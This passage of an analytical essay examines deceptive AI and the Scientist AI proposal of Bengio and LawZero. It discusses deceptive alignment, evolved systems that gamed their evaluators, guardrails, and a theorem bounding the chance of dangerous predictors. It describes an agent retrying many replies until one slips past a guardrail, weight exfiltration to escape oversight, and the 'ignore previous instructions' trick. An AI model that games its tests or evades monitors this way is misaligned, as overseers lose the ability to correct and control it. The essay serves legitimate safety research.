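Jose proposes finding out what objectives generally look like inside the kinds of system that matter, an approach he calls high-level interpretability. Researchers could then search a particular system for its objective, translate the objective into terms people understand, and train the system according to how much they like it. Jose admits this will probably be very difficult.

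The commenter who corrected him about Ofria saw a problem with training on internal features. Suppose Ofria had tested organisms for features that tended to go with slow replication, instead of measuring their speed. He would probably have ended up with fast replicators that had those features. Developers could make the same mistake if they reward models for objectives that look good under an interpretability tool.

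Another commenter argued that people could see a system's internal representations perfectly and still fail if the system interpreted their feedback badly. Jose replied that judging an objective is much easier than judging a plan. A plan can look good and turn out badly, but he thinks the objective that looks best really is best, provided the tool reads it accurately. This answers part of the problem in the Ofria example, but only if the tool stays accurate under pressure from training. The proposal also assumes there is an objective to read. If Belrose and Pope are right that goals are mostly summaries people apply to a model's behaviour, researchers may find nothing inside the network that corresponds to an objective.

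A third commenter said that if Jose's proposal worked, nobody would need to worry about deception in particular, because the system would be aligned. Jose agreed. He had written about deep deception because he thought the problem was easy to overlook.

### Does a predictor have anything to gain?

The argument applies to a predictor only if deceiving people would help it achieve something. When developers train a predictor on fixed past records, deception can't lower the loss, because nobody reads an answer before the program scores it. The other premises might still be true, since the predictor might search through options, understand people very well and combine its skills in surprising ways. But training would reinforce only the combinations that gave more accurate answers to the recorded questions.

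The example of the 1,000 assistants has a very different result for predictors. Suppose a developer has 1,000 saved versions of a predictor that all score the same on old questions, and ten of them would mislead people after release. A detector catches eight of the ten. The developer has no reason to prefer the remaining two, because misleading people never improved their scores. If the developer picks at random from the 992 versions that passed, the chance of choosing a misleading one is about 0.2%, compared with 1% without the detector. A detector of this quality is therefore useful unless deception improves the score, in which case it is nearly useless.

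A predictor trained on fixed records can still give people a false impression of what it has learned. In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored the objects. Food and poison had always alternated, so the networks only had to reverse whatever had happened last. The problem disappeared when the researchers randomised the order. Selection did not favour a better disguise, as it had with Ofria's organisms, because misleading the researchers did not improve the networks' scores.

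Premise 1 becomes true if developers score forecasts after people have read and acted on them, as in the bank example, where understating the risk of a run could improve the score. Selection could favour understated forecasts without any model reasoning about readers, which is deep deception in Jose's sense. Suppressing thoughts about readers' reactions wouldn't prevent this, because a habit of slightly understating small risks would score just as well.

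Gathering information can have the same effect. Suppose a predictor can request experiments during training and earns a better score when the results help it answer the current question. It gets more results from requests that reviewers approve without much checking, which puts it in nearly the same position as the system in Soares's story. Requiring it to optimize only for accuracy wouldn't help, because avoiding review improves its accuracy. The fixed dataset that Bengio and colleagues require does rule this out, because results already in the dataset don't depend on how carefully anyone reviewed a request.

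An internal goal could also make premise 1 true. If a predictor developed one, suppressing deceptive thoughts might not be enough. The predictor could follow a rule such as "be especially careful with questions that resemble the archive", which would make it behave well in training and less well elsewhere. Ofria's organisms reacted to the test inputs in a similar way. Unlike deliberate deceptive alignment, following this rule doesn't require the predictor to know about its training. However, training on fixed records wouldn't favour the rule over plain accuracy, so the predictor would have to acquire it by accident or from a later stage of training.

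Even a perfectly honest predictor could become part of a deceptive system. Suppose a company connects one to a simple planning program whose only goal is to finish experiments quickly. The program uses the predictor to estimate how long the laboratory will take if the program sends the batch today, splits it into twelve parts, or waits until Friday and sends some small requests first. The honest estimates are nine days, four days and one day, so the program chooses Friday. Neither part contains a deceptive thought, but the operators have lost their chance to inspect the batch properly. The deception comes from the program's goal, so making the predictor more honest wouldn't prevent it. But the company could ask the same predictor whether the operators would object if they knew why the program had chosen Friday.

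## Training a predictor without rewarding the effects of its predictions

Selection favours misleading people only where doing so improves a score. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor, the Scientist AI, that should never score better by misleading people. Software first rewrites every source as either an observed fact or a record that somebody said something. The predictor then estimates whether what people said is true. Training pushes its estimates towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. After training, ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, selects which answers to release, and a guardrail withholds those that look too dangerous.

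### Marking who said what

The dataset contains only two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act is a record that a particular person or organisation said something, with the source, venue and date. Most ordinary text goes into the second category. For example, one record is that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. Text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", is also recorded as something that somebody said.

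The software rewrites orders too. LawZero expects this to weaken the trick of telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, because the predictor would treat the order only as something someone wrote. However, an attacker might still fool the rewriting software.

It isn't always obvious whether a statement should be recorded as a fact or a claim. Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as claims, so that the predictor need not treat the current consensus as true. Yet they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, though both are conclusions from many observations. Mistakes matter because the predictor treats recorded facts as true but can treat claims as possibly false. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he was fairly sure that a small percentage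 of errors would make little difference.

He expects the most important source of facts to be computer programs, whose outputs nobody can dispute. The predictor learns little about people from these facts, which are included mainly to teach it a notation in which a sentence in factual form is about the world and not about a speaker. People can later use the same form to ask about psychology or politics, where the data consist almost entirely of claims.

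### Estimating whether claims are true

The predictor must consider the truth of a claim as one possible reason someone made it. Suppose the swindler from the earlier example and a geologist both write that a mine contains gold. The swindler would write this whether or not it was true. The geologist would write it 90% of the time if there were gold and 5% of the time if there were none. If the predictor starts with a 10% chance of gold, the swindler's claim leaves it at 10%, and the geologist's raises it to 67%. A second geologist's claim would raise it to 97% if they had checked independently, but would not change it if they had copied the first.

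Training can improve these estimates even if nobody ever digs up the mine. In a simplified version, the predictor gives the first geologist's report a probability of

$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.05=0.135$$

before seeing it. The program can score this number because it has the report. It can then reduce the loss by adjusting the estimated chance of gold or the estimates of how the geologist behaves. The estimated chance of gold also has to fit the mine's accounts, any measurements and what other people wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to explain all these records more compactly than a separate account of each speaker would.

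There are too many unknowns to consider them all, so a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few statements that seem relevant, such as that the mine contains gold or that the writer owns shares in it. The predictor gives each statement a probability and can average over several sets of statements to reach its answer. Users can also see the statements, much like a sketch of a proof.

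The target of all this training is the posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior, $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records, and $y$ is the statement in question, given some context $x$. The prior favours causal models with short descriptions. The predictor's own answer is $Q(y\mid x)$, and Bengio and colleagues call $Q$ honest insofar as it approximates $P_n$ and doesn't depend on what the answer will bring about. An honest predictor can still be wrong. More computation brings $Q$ closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself may be far from the truth if the data are poor. If hostile hypotheses carry weight in the posterior, an honest predictor will reproduce that weight.

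### A ban on rewarding consequences

LawZero illustrates the problem of influence with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. The first section described a ban on favouring a predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. This ban, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, removes this kind of incentive.

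The ban covers consequences that developers predict or desire, as well as those that occur. Developers therefore can't train the predictor to favor any outcome, even a harmless one, and must rely on the guardrail to prevent harm.

The predictor still has to learn about the future, including the effects of its own answers. One way to arrange this is to split the loss into two parts:

$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D_n)+J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}};\operatorname{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})).$$

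The first part scores how well the predictor explains the recorded data. The second trains the predictor's forecasts to agree with those explanations. The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means "stop-gradient", which prevents the second part from altering the explanations. For example, the predictor might learn from old bank runs how depositors react to bad news. Training could then use that knowledge to produce forecasts about next year's banks, without waiting a year to score them.

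This works only if the same causes operate in the future as in the past, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly require. This requirement is easy to accept for physics, but more doubtful for how people would react to a forecaster more trusted than any before it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that earlier researchers had assumed an oracle would need reinforcement learning, with a reward for making good predictions in the future. Such an oracle might lie now if this led people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict, and the most predictable world might be one without people. A predictor scored only on a fixed archive can't gain from either of these effects.

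### The same idea as a symmetry

Training code might favour some consequences of a model's predictions without explicitly rewarding any. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second definition, based on how training treats different predictors, regardless of the code.

Take any rearrangement $\sigma$ of the possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all the prior's probabilities. Apply the same rearrangement to the questions, and write $\sigma Q$ for the resulting predictor, so that

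$$\sigma Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x).$$

The objective is consequence-invariant if $J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$ for every such rearrangement $\sigma$. The training process is invariant if a step from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the step between their rearranged versions.

The earlier bank example has a symmetry of this kind. Swapping "run" with "no run", and every published forecast $p$ with $1-p$, leaves the curve of reactions unchanged. If the world contains only the bank, and the prior gives the two sides equal weight, the swap turns a predictor that answers 5% into one that answers 95%. An invariant objective has to give both the same score, so it can't favor the panic or the calm bank, although the customers would prefer the calm one. In a realistic world, a rearrangement would also have to account for everything that follows from a run, so useful symmetries are harder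 to find.

The Bayesian posterior always has this symmetry, because Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the data, and the rearrangement changes neither. A predictor that answers 50% to every question also has it, so the symmetry doesn't guarantee accuracy. A partly trained predictor will almost certainly lack it, because its mistakes are uneven. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the symmetry of the objective and the training process, but not of every predictor produced during training.

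They argue that an objective that rewards outcomes must break the symmetry. Beyond that, it is unclear how closely the two definitions match. For instance, they haven't shown that the split loss above satisfies the second definition, and they accept that it would be hard to check by testing a finished system.

### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show what the symmetry prevents. A number $z$ starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor publishes a probability $q$ that the next step will be upward. If $q$ is between 25% and 75%, publishing it makes it the actual probability. If $q$ is outside that range, the actual probability becomes the nearer limit. Every forecast within the range is therefore correct once published, so accuracy can't determine which one the predictor should give.

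The formula in the July 2026 version of the paper doesn't quite produce this behaviour. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves up if the number is at least $q$, which happens with probability $1-q$. A forecast of 70% would lead to a 30% chance of moving up, and only a forecast of 50% would be accurate. Reversing the inequality makes the formula match the description in the text and doesn't change the conclusion about steering.

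The relevant symmetry is a mirror that swaps up with down and each forecast $q$ with $1-q$. If the prior treats mirrored forecasts as equally likely, an invariant predictor must satisfy

$$Q(\text{up}\mid z)=Q(\text{down}\mid -z)=1-Q(\text{up}\mid -z).$$

Let $b(z)=Q(\text{up}\mid z)-\tfrac12$ be the predictor's bias at $z$, which is positive when it pushes the number up. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

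$$b(-z)=-b(z).$$

Any push upward at 5 must come with an equal push downward at −5. The table shows four predictors, all perfectly accurate.

| Effect on the number | Forecast of "up" at −5 | Forecast of "up" at 5 | Does the symmetry allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders freely | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Moves to 10 from either side | 75% | 75% | No |
| Returns to zero | 75% | 25% | Yes |
| Moves to 10 or −10, whichever side it is on | 25% | 75% | Yes |

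An invariant predictor can't steer to 10 from every starting point, because it would have to push upward at −5 as well as at 5. It can steer back to zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because zero is its own mirror image. The predictor in the last row is another exception, because it reliably moves the number away from zero, in a random direction. The symmetry therefore doesn't prevent harm that occurs whenever the number gets far from zero.

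The result also depends on the prior. If the prior already assigned probability 1 to the system publishing the forecasts that steer to 10, those forecasts would be the correct posterior, and the predictor that gives them would count as invariant.

A variation of the example removes the exceptions for particular targets. In it, the number moves around a ring, and coin tosses after release shift its starting position so that every position is equally likely. Because every rotation of the ring is a symmetry, the predictor must make the same forecast everywhere. It can push the number around the ring but can't make it settle anywhere. The protection this symmetry gives against a real harm depends on how many equally likely alternatives that harm has. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse this.

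### Treating a forecast as an intervention

Releasing a forecast is an action, so the design has a separate variable, $\widetilde Q$, for what the system releases. Developers can then ask for

$$Q(y\mid x,\operatorname{do}(\widetilde Q=q)),$$

the chance of $y$ if someone sets the released forecast to $q$. The "do" notation, standard in research on causality, distinguishes setting a value from observing it.

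Suppose 10% of banks are insolvent, and a newspaper prints warnings about 80% of the insolvent banks and 5% of the sound ones. A bank named in a warning then has a 64% chance of being insolvent. If an editor instead picks a bank at random and prints a warning about it, the chance that it is insolvent is still 10%, and any increase in the chance of a run comes from the warning. A predictor that confused these two cases would attribute runs to warnings when bad loans had caused them.

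Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the difference with toy situations in which forecasts change outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. During training, the predictor can work out what releasing a forecast would cause, but no correction is passed back to it through the effects of the release. It can learn how readers would react to a published forecast of 5% without getting a better score if they react well.

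When each of several forecasts would come true if released, as in the bank example, the scaffold chooses among them using rules that people can read and change, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

### Deciding what to release

The guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate danger. Designers first specify a harmful event $H$. For each answer, the scaffold asks how likely $H$ is if it releases the answer and how likely $H$ is if it releases nothing. It compares the two in log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

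$$\Delta=\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\operatorname{do}(\text{release }q))-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\operatorname{do}(\text{release nothing}))\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is the context, which can include earlier questions. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the user gets no prediction.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. LawZero doesn't say how likely the harm would be without an answer. If it were 1%, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7, meaning the answer would make the odds of harm about 42 times higher, and the system would withhold the answer.

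Log-odds can give strange results for more common risks. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raises a risk from 1% to 2% but release one that raises a risk from 50% to 60%. Small increases can also add up, since ten answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds would all pass but could together raise a risk from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this second problem and suggest giving the whole deployment a limited risk budget, but leave the details to later designs.

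The comparison also assumes that saying nothing is safe. Withholding a forecast about an epidemic could lead to deaths, and they say such cases need a separate analysis. They also don't solve the problem of defining harm. They think finding a definition that withstands strong optimization would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, and they hope an imperfect one is good enough for a guardrail.

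If the predictor underestimates a danger, the guardrail will underestimate it too. The safety theorem in the next section is about how likely training is to produce a predictor that makes enough of these errors to cause harm.

### A predictor that ignores itself

Some objections to the Scientist AI are about its 2025 version, which was supposed to predict the world without modelling itself. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* calls this idea philosophically difficult. Ignoring itself could also make the predictor less accurate, because a forecast that doesn't account for its own effects can become wrong once people read it.

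The 2026 design largely addresses this objection because the scaffold can query the predictor about what would happen after each possible release. However, the archive may still contain few records of how people react to a forecaster they trust.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* also argues that a system can't discover causes from passive data alone and must either take actions or make causal assumptions. Ice cream sales and drownings, for example, rise together because both depend on the weather. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to make, such as that causes come before effects and people usually use causal language correctly. The author answered that such a system would only index what people already know.

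Bengio and colleagues do build in the assumption about time. A stronger reply is that the archive can include randomised trials and other experiments, not only passive observations. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. The predictor would still depend on others to choose informative experiments, which is the disadvantage to be expected from Gwern's argument about agents.

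### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A network may compute information that it never expresses in its answers. The problem of extracting this information is called eliciting latent knowledge. An ordinary language model answers as some person would, even if its internal activity contains better information.

The Scientist AI is meant to reduce this problem by stating its unknowns in plain language. People can ask about them directly, and the probabilities the predictor gives to the Explainer's statements feed into its final answer. A plausible story that doesn't support the answer should make those probabilities inconsistent, which the loss penalises. However, Bengio and colleagues accept that some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words, so it could affect the answers without the Explainer being able to report it.

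The predictor could learn to misread even a clear sentence, for example by taking "the mine contains gold" to mean "a careful geologist would say that the mine contains gold". Bengio and colleagues expect such a misreading to explain the data less well than the correct reading, because it would also have to fit measurements, contradictions and other people's statements. This is plausible if the training data contains cases of careful geologists being wrong. Without such cases, the two readings predict nearly the same records, so training does little to favor the correct one.

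One proposed test is to give a trained system pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim. Other tests would check whether its answers stay the same when people rephrase or translate the question. These tests could catch a predictor that often confuses facts with claims, but they would be less useful for questions whose answers the testers don't know.

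### An honest predictor inside an agent

An honest answer can also describe a dangerous plan. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. The Scientist AI predictor only returns probabilities, but a planning program could use them to find such a plan, as in the laboratory example. As LawZero acknowledges, the predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no motivation to uphold that principle.

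The scaffold can also check each plan with the guardrail. But a program that searches for plans will also find dangerous ones that the guardrail mistakenly approves. If the guardrail approves one dangerous plan in 10,000, a program that tries a million dangerous plans will find about a hundred that pass.

Bengio raised this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview, comparing it to the jailbreaks people use on chatbots. He thinks no guardrail can withstand a completely adversarial agent. He wants to train the planner and the guardrail together as one network, which would also estimate how reliable its own answers are. Training would then keep the planner from optimizing heavily where the guardrail is unreliable. He believes this agent could have safety guarantees similar to the predictor's, but the 2026 paper doesn't cover such an agent. Someone could also remove the guardrail on purpose, and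 Bengio said preventing this would take international agreements as well as technical work.

### From requirements to a working system

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for rewriting the sources but give no finished algorithm. They also leave the loss largely open, requiring mainly that the posterior be its only minimum. The paper is theoretical, and they present several of its main assumptions as things to test in a real system, including the assumption that factual language will keep its meaning outside mathematics and code.

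Before the paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two kinds of experiment his team planned. The first would train small models of fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch on the rewritten data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The second would take a large existing model and train it further with the new objective. This is much cheaper and gives a more capable system, but it loses the mathematical guarantee because the starting model may already have unwanted goals. Bengio hopes deception will fall as this training continues, without any loss of ability.

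A drop in benchmark scores would not by itself show that the new objective makes a model less capable. When Bengio's team trained open models a little further, most of them did worse on standard benchmarks, whatever the training data. Bengio suspects that the original developers had fitted the models too closely to those tests.

He thought LawZero could afford a proof of concept, but that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions of dollars. His first goal is a guardrail for other companies' agents that they could use without replacing their existing models. In July 2026, LawZero still described the experiments as proposals and said it was researching agents built on the predictor.

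## Can the chance of a dangerous predictor be bounded?

In practice, training a Scientist AI would stop short of the Bayesian posterior and could produce any of a huge number of imperfect predictors. Some of these might underestimate danger in ways that make the guardrail fail to prevent serious harm.

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar loss before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The proof takes only a few lines, so the theorem's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether this product is small.

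### Which predictors count as dangerous

Designers first specify a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight by copying its weights to an outside server. They then compare a deployment in which the system gives every answer that its guardrail lets through with one in which it never answers at all. The residual risk of a predictor $Q$ is

$$a_H(Q)=\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \operatorname{do}(\text{deploy }\gamma_Q))-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \operatorname{do}(\text{release nothing}))\bigr),$$

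where $\gamma_Q$ is the predictor with its guardrail. The predictor is dangerous if this risk exceeds a threshold $A_{\text{safe}}$ that the designers choose. A threshold of 0.7, for example, would allow the whole deployment to roughly double the odds of harm. The guardrail has a separate threshold, which applies to one answer at a time.

In this definition, the guardrail uses $Q$, but the probability of harm comes from the posterior $P_n$. A predictor therefore counts as dangerous only if the posterior assigns a high enough probability to the harm.

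### The theorem and its proof

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into loss bands, each covering a narrow range of loss. This loss is an ideal quantity that measures disagreement with the posterior over a large fixed family of questions, including questions about the future. Only the posterior has zero loss. A deceptively aligned predictor could match an honest one on every old record, but its ideal loss is above zero if it would answer any question in the family falsely. Nobody can calculate this loss exactly, because nobody can calculate the posterior.

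Let $\nu_0$ be the probability distribution over predictors that random starting weights produce, and $\nu_t$ the distribution after $t$ training steps. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of dangerous predictors. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band $B$ at the start:

$$R_{\text{shell}}=\max_B\ \nu_0(\mathcal{A}\mid B).$$

$C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how far training can multiply this share. At every step and in every band,

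$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal{A}\mid B).$$

The theorem is then

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To prove it, write the chance of a dangerous predictor as an average over the bands, and replace the share in each band with its upper limit:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A})=\sum_B \nu_t(\mathcal{A}\mid B)\,\nu_t(B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B\nu_t(B)=C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

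The last step holds because the probabilities of landing in each band add up to 1. The argument also assumes that training never produces predictors that had zero probability at the start.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which training multiplies the dangerous share in every band by 50.

| Loss band | Dangerous share at the start | Dangerous share after training | Chance that training ends in this band |
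|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 50 in a billion | 1% |
| Middle | 4 in a billion | 200 in a billion | 9% |
| Low | 2 in a billion | 100 in a billion | 90% |

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is 4 in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 50, so the theorem limits the chance of a dangerous predictor to 200 in a billion, or one in 5 million. The actual chance is about 109 in a billion. The bound doesn't depend on how much training moves predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, because the theorem compares trained predictors only with untrained ones in the same band.

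The bound holds at every step of training. This matters because training could pass through dangerous predictors on its way to a safe one, and developers might stop at one of them. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's would be. But this result doesn't specify how much computation is enough, and after any finite amount of training the predictor may still give confident wrong answers to some rare questions.

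LawZero claims that accuracy and safety reinforce one another. The simpler result supports this, at least in the long run, but the theorem doesn't, because it uses the worst band and so gives the same bound for accurate and inaccurate predictors.

### Ten thousand coordinated errors

The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gave an early version using the board game Go. Suppose only one move in a hundred is good enough, and a player needs about a hundred good moves to beat a reasonable opponent. A player who moves at random then wins with a probability of about $0.01^{100}=10^{-200}$. Bengio proposed measuring how agentic a system is by how unlikely its success would be by chance. On this measure, predictors that bias their answers to gain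 power occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, so the guardrail would have to approve a long series of harmful replies. Bengio and colleagues suppose that this takes 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

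$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They describe the 1% as illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual share of dangerous predictors, whatever causes their errors.

The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers. It would have to rely on whatever history each question contains, or follow a fixed rule whose errors advance the plan without tracking its progress.

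### One cause for many errors

It isn't reasonable to assume that a neural network's answers are independent, because the network computes them all with the same weights, so one fault can affect thousands of them. In the *Story Imprinting* experiment, for example, 100 harmful stories changed a model's advice in many different conversations. Similarly, a guardrail that judged each reply separately and overlooked harm that builds up slowly might make most of the chatbot errors for that one reason.

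Suppose one predictor in a million in some band has a single internal cause that produces every error needed for the harm. The next table uses this invented figure and keeps the paper's 1% for each independent error.

| Errors the harm requires | Dangerous share if all errors are independent | Dangerous share if one predictor in a million has a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 1% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
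| 100 | $10^{-200}$ | about 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | $10^{-20{,}000}$ | about 1 in a million |

If the errors share a common cause, it hardly matters whether the harm requires a hundred of them or ten thousand. The top row shows a different limitation, which is that dangerous predictors aren't rare when one wrong answer is enough to cause harm, as it might be for a question about making a toxin.

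The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ corresponds to about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. If every extra bit of description halved a predictor's share, as in Solomonoff induction, any fault that takes less than 8 kilobytes to describe would be more common than the illustration suggests. The fault "overlook harm that builds up slowly" probably takes far less, at least in a network that already represents harm and time. Such a fault could still be extremely rare, since a 300-bit description would give it a share of about $10^{-90}$. However, random networks aren't random programs, so neither figure is an estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$.

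Bengio and colleagues consider one common cause, an optimizer hidden in the network's weights. They argue that it would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or produce a coherent pattern of errors on safety questions, which they expect to be rare because the loss penalises it. This argument is strongest for broad faults. A predictor that failed to predict every slow harm would also misjudge recorded cases of addiction or fraud, and training could correct it. A fault that affected only one chatbot's replies would be much harder to notice, but it should also be rarer because it would need a more specific description.

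### An agent that keeps trying

A chatbot trying to cause harm could also supply the coordination itself, by writing many versions of each reply and sending whichever one passed the guardrail. The planning program finds the guardrail's mistakes in the same way, by testing many plans. The calculation above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the guardrail must wrongly approve 10,000 particular replies.

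Suppose it can try 1,000 harmful versions at each turn, and the guardrail wrongly approves each with an independent probability of 1%. The chance that at least one passes is $1-0.99^{1000}$, or about 99.996%. The chance that this happens on all 10,000 turns is about 65%, compared with $10^{-20000}$ if it could try only one version per turn. The 1,000 is invented too, but the 1% and the 10,000 turns are not, and the calculation keeps the paper's assumption of independence. The guardrail would probably fail on all 10,000 turns even though it has no goal and its errors follow no pattern.

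The theorem still holds in this case, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be large because most predictors in the band would count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their argument both adversarial questions and the safety of agents built around the predictor. This exclusion is significant for a guardrail because its main purpose is to monitor untrusted agents.

### How much training can multiply the share

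Winning strategies in Go are also rare, but training finds them because it rewards winning. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is $10^{-12}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is $10^{12}$, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability. Bengio and colleagues accept that the theorem is just algebra once we assume a limit on how much training multiplies the dangerous share.

They expect that limit to be low because of consequence-invariance. To find a rare dangerous predictor, training would need some signal that it was getting closer to one, and consequence-invariant training provides no such signal. Training can still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they tend to share some feature, such as capability or a good fit to the data, that it favours for another reason.

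Training could greatly increase the share of dangerous networks by accident. Suppose that in some band, one random network in a trillion has a coherent picture of the world, one in a thousand of those coherent networks is dangerous, and no incoherent network is. The dangerous share before training is then $10^{-15}$. If nearly every trained network in the band has a coherent picture, the share after training is about one in a thousand. Training has multiplied it by about $10^{12}$ without rewarding networks for any consequences of their predictions.

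These numbers are also invented. The objection is weaker in bands with very low loss, because a random network could hardly predict that well without a coherent picture, and training would have less to add. It is stronger in the middle bands, where an unstructured network and a capable one with a few serious faults might have the same loss.

The earlier dispute about counting hidden goals also applies here. If training picked at random from the networks in a band, the starting share of dangerous predictors would determine the chance of getting one. Real training favors some networks over others, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ has to cover all of these biases. Adding noise during training might weaken an accidental bias toward dangerous predictors, but Bengio and colleagues leave this for later study.

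### Errors on rare questions

A dangerous predictor's errors, like the rare lies of a deceptively aligned model, may barely raise its average loss. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to harm when the posterior probability is 30%. This raises its expected loss on that question by about 0.78 nats. If it makes 10,000 such errors among a trillion equally weighted questions, its average loss rises by less than a hundred-millionth of a nat.

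Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give a minimum total weight to safety questions, which include every question about harm that the guardrail uses. Suppose a billion safety questions together receive 1% of the weight. The 10,000 errors now raise the average loss by about 0.00000008 nats, ten times more than before but still almost nothing. If the same fault affected all billion safety questions, the loss would rise by 0.0078 nats, which training is much more likely to detect. So the requirement mostly helps with widespread faults, because it sets a minimum for safety questions as a group and an individual question can still have very little weight.

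However, the theorem only requires dangerous predictors to be rare among predictors with the same loss, even if that loss is low. A predictor can be slightly wrong in many ways, and most of them are unrelated to any particular harm.

### A sharper bound

An appendix to the paper turns this reasoning into a separate bound for each band:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}\mid B)\le \exp\bigl(K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\ln N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\bigr).$$

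Only the last term makes the bound smaller. The other three can offset it.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $K_B(t)$ | How well features that training responds to, such as gradients, can single out dangerous predictors |
| $K_B^{\mu}$ | How much the random starting weights favour dangerous predictors, compared with an even spread over the band |
| $\ln N_H(B)$ | How many different patterns of error could cause the harm, on a logarithmic scale |
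| $d_B\Psi_B$ | How rare each pattern is under an even spread |

Designers can influence some of these terms. For example, if the starting weights give every event a probability near 50%, a new network is unlikely to rate a serious danger as negligible, which helps keep $K_B^{\mu}$ low.

The rarity term is easiest to understand in an idealised case. Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question it could get wrong. In a band where every direction is equally likely, the arrow rarely points mainly towards the few dimensions that matter for the harm. If there are $d$ dimensions and $m$ of them matter, the average share of the arrow's squared length in those dimensions is $m/d$. The probability that this share reaches some higher value $v$ is at most

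$$\exp\left[-\frac d2\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

The paper gives no numbers here, but if, for example, 10,000 of a million dimensions matter, the average share is 1%. If causing the harm requires a share of 2%, the exponent is about −1,957, and the dangerous share is at most about $10^{-850}$. If it requires a share of 50%, the exponent is about −807,000.

The difference between these two cases matters because the other terms may also be large. Bengio and colleagues expect $K_B(t)$ and $\ln N_H(B)$ to grow roughly with the number of errors that matter, rather than with the far larger number of possible questions. With 10,000 such errors, each term could run into the thousands. Terms of that size would outweigh 1,957 and make the bound useless, but would barely affect 807,000. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on how concentrated a predictor's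 errors must be for it to cause the harm, which nobody has measured for a real system.

Directions aren't equally likely either. The loss barely changes in some of them, such as those affecting rarely weighted questions, so a band stretches further that way and contains more predictors with large errors there. If these directions overlapped with the harmful ones, the average share in the example might be 2% instead of 1%, and reaching 2% would then be ordinary. The paper acknowledges that a 2% share can stop being rare in this way.

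### Testing a claim of rarity

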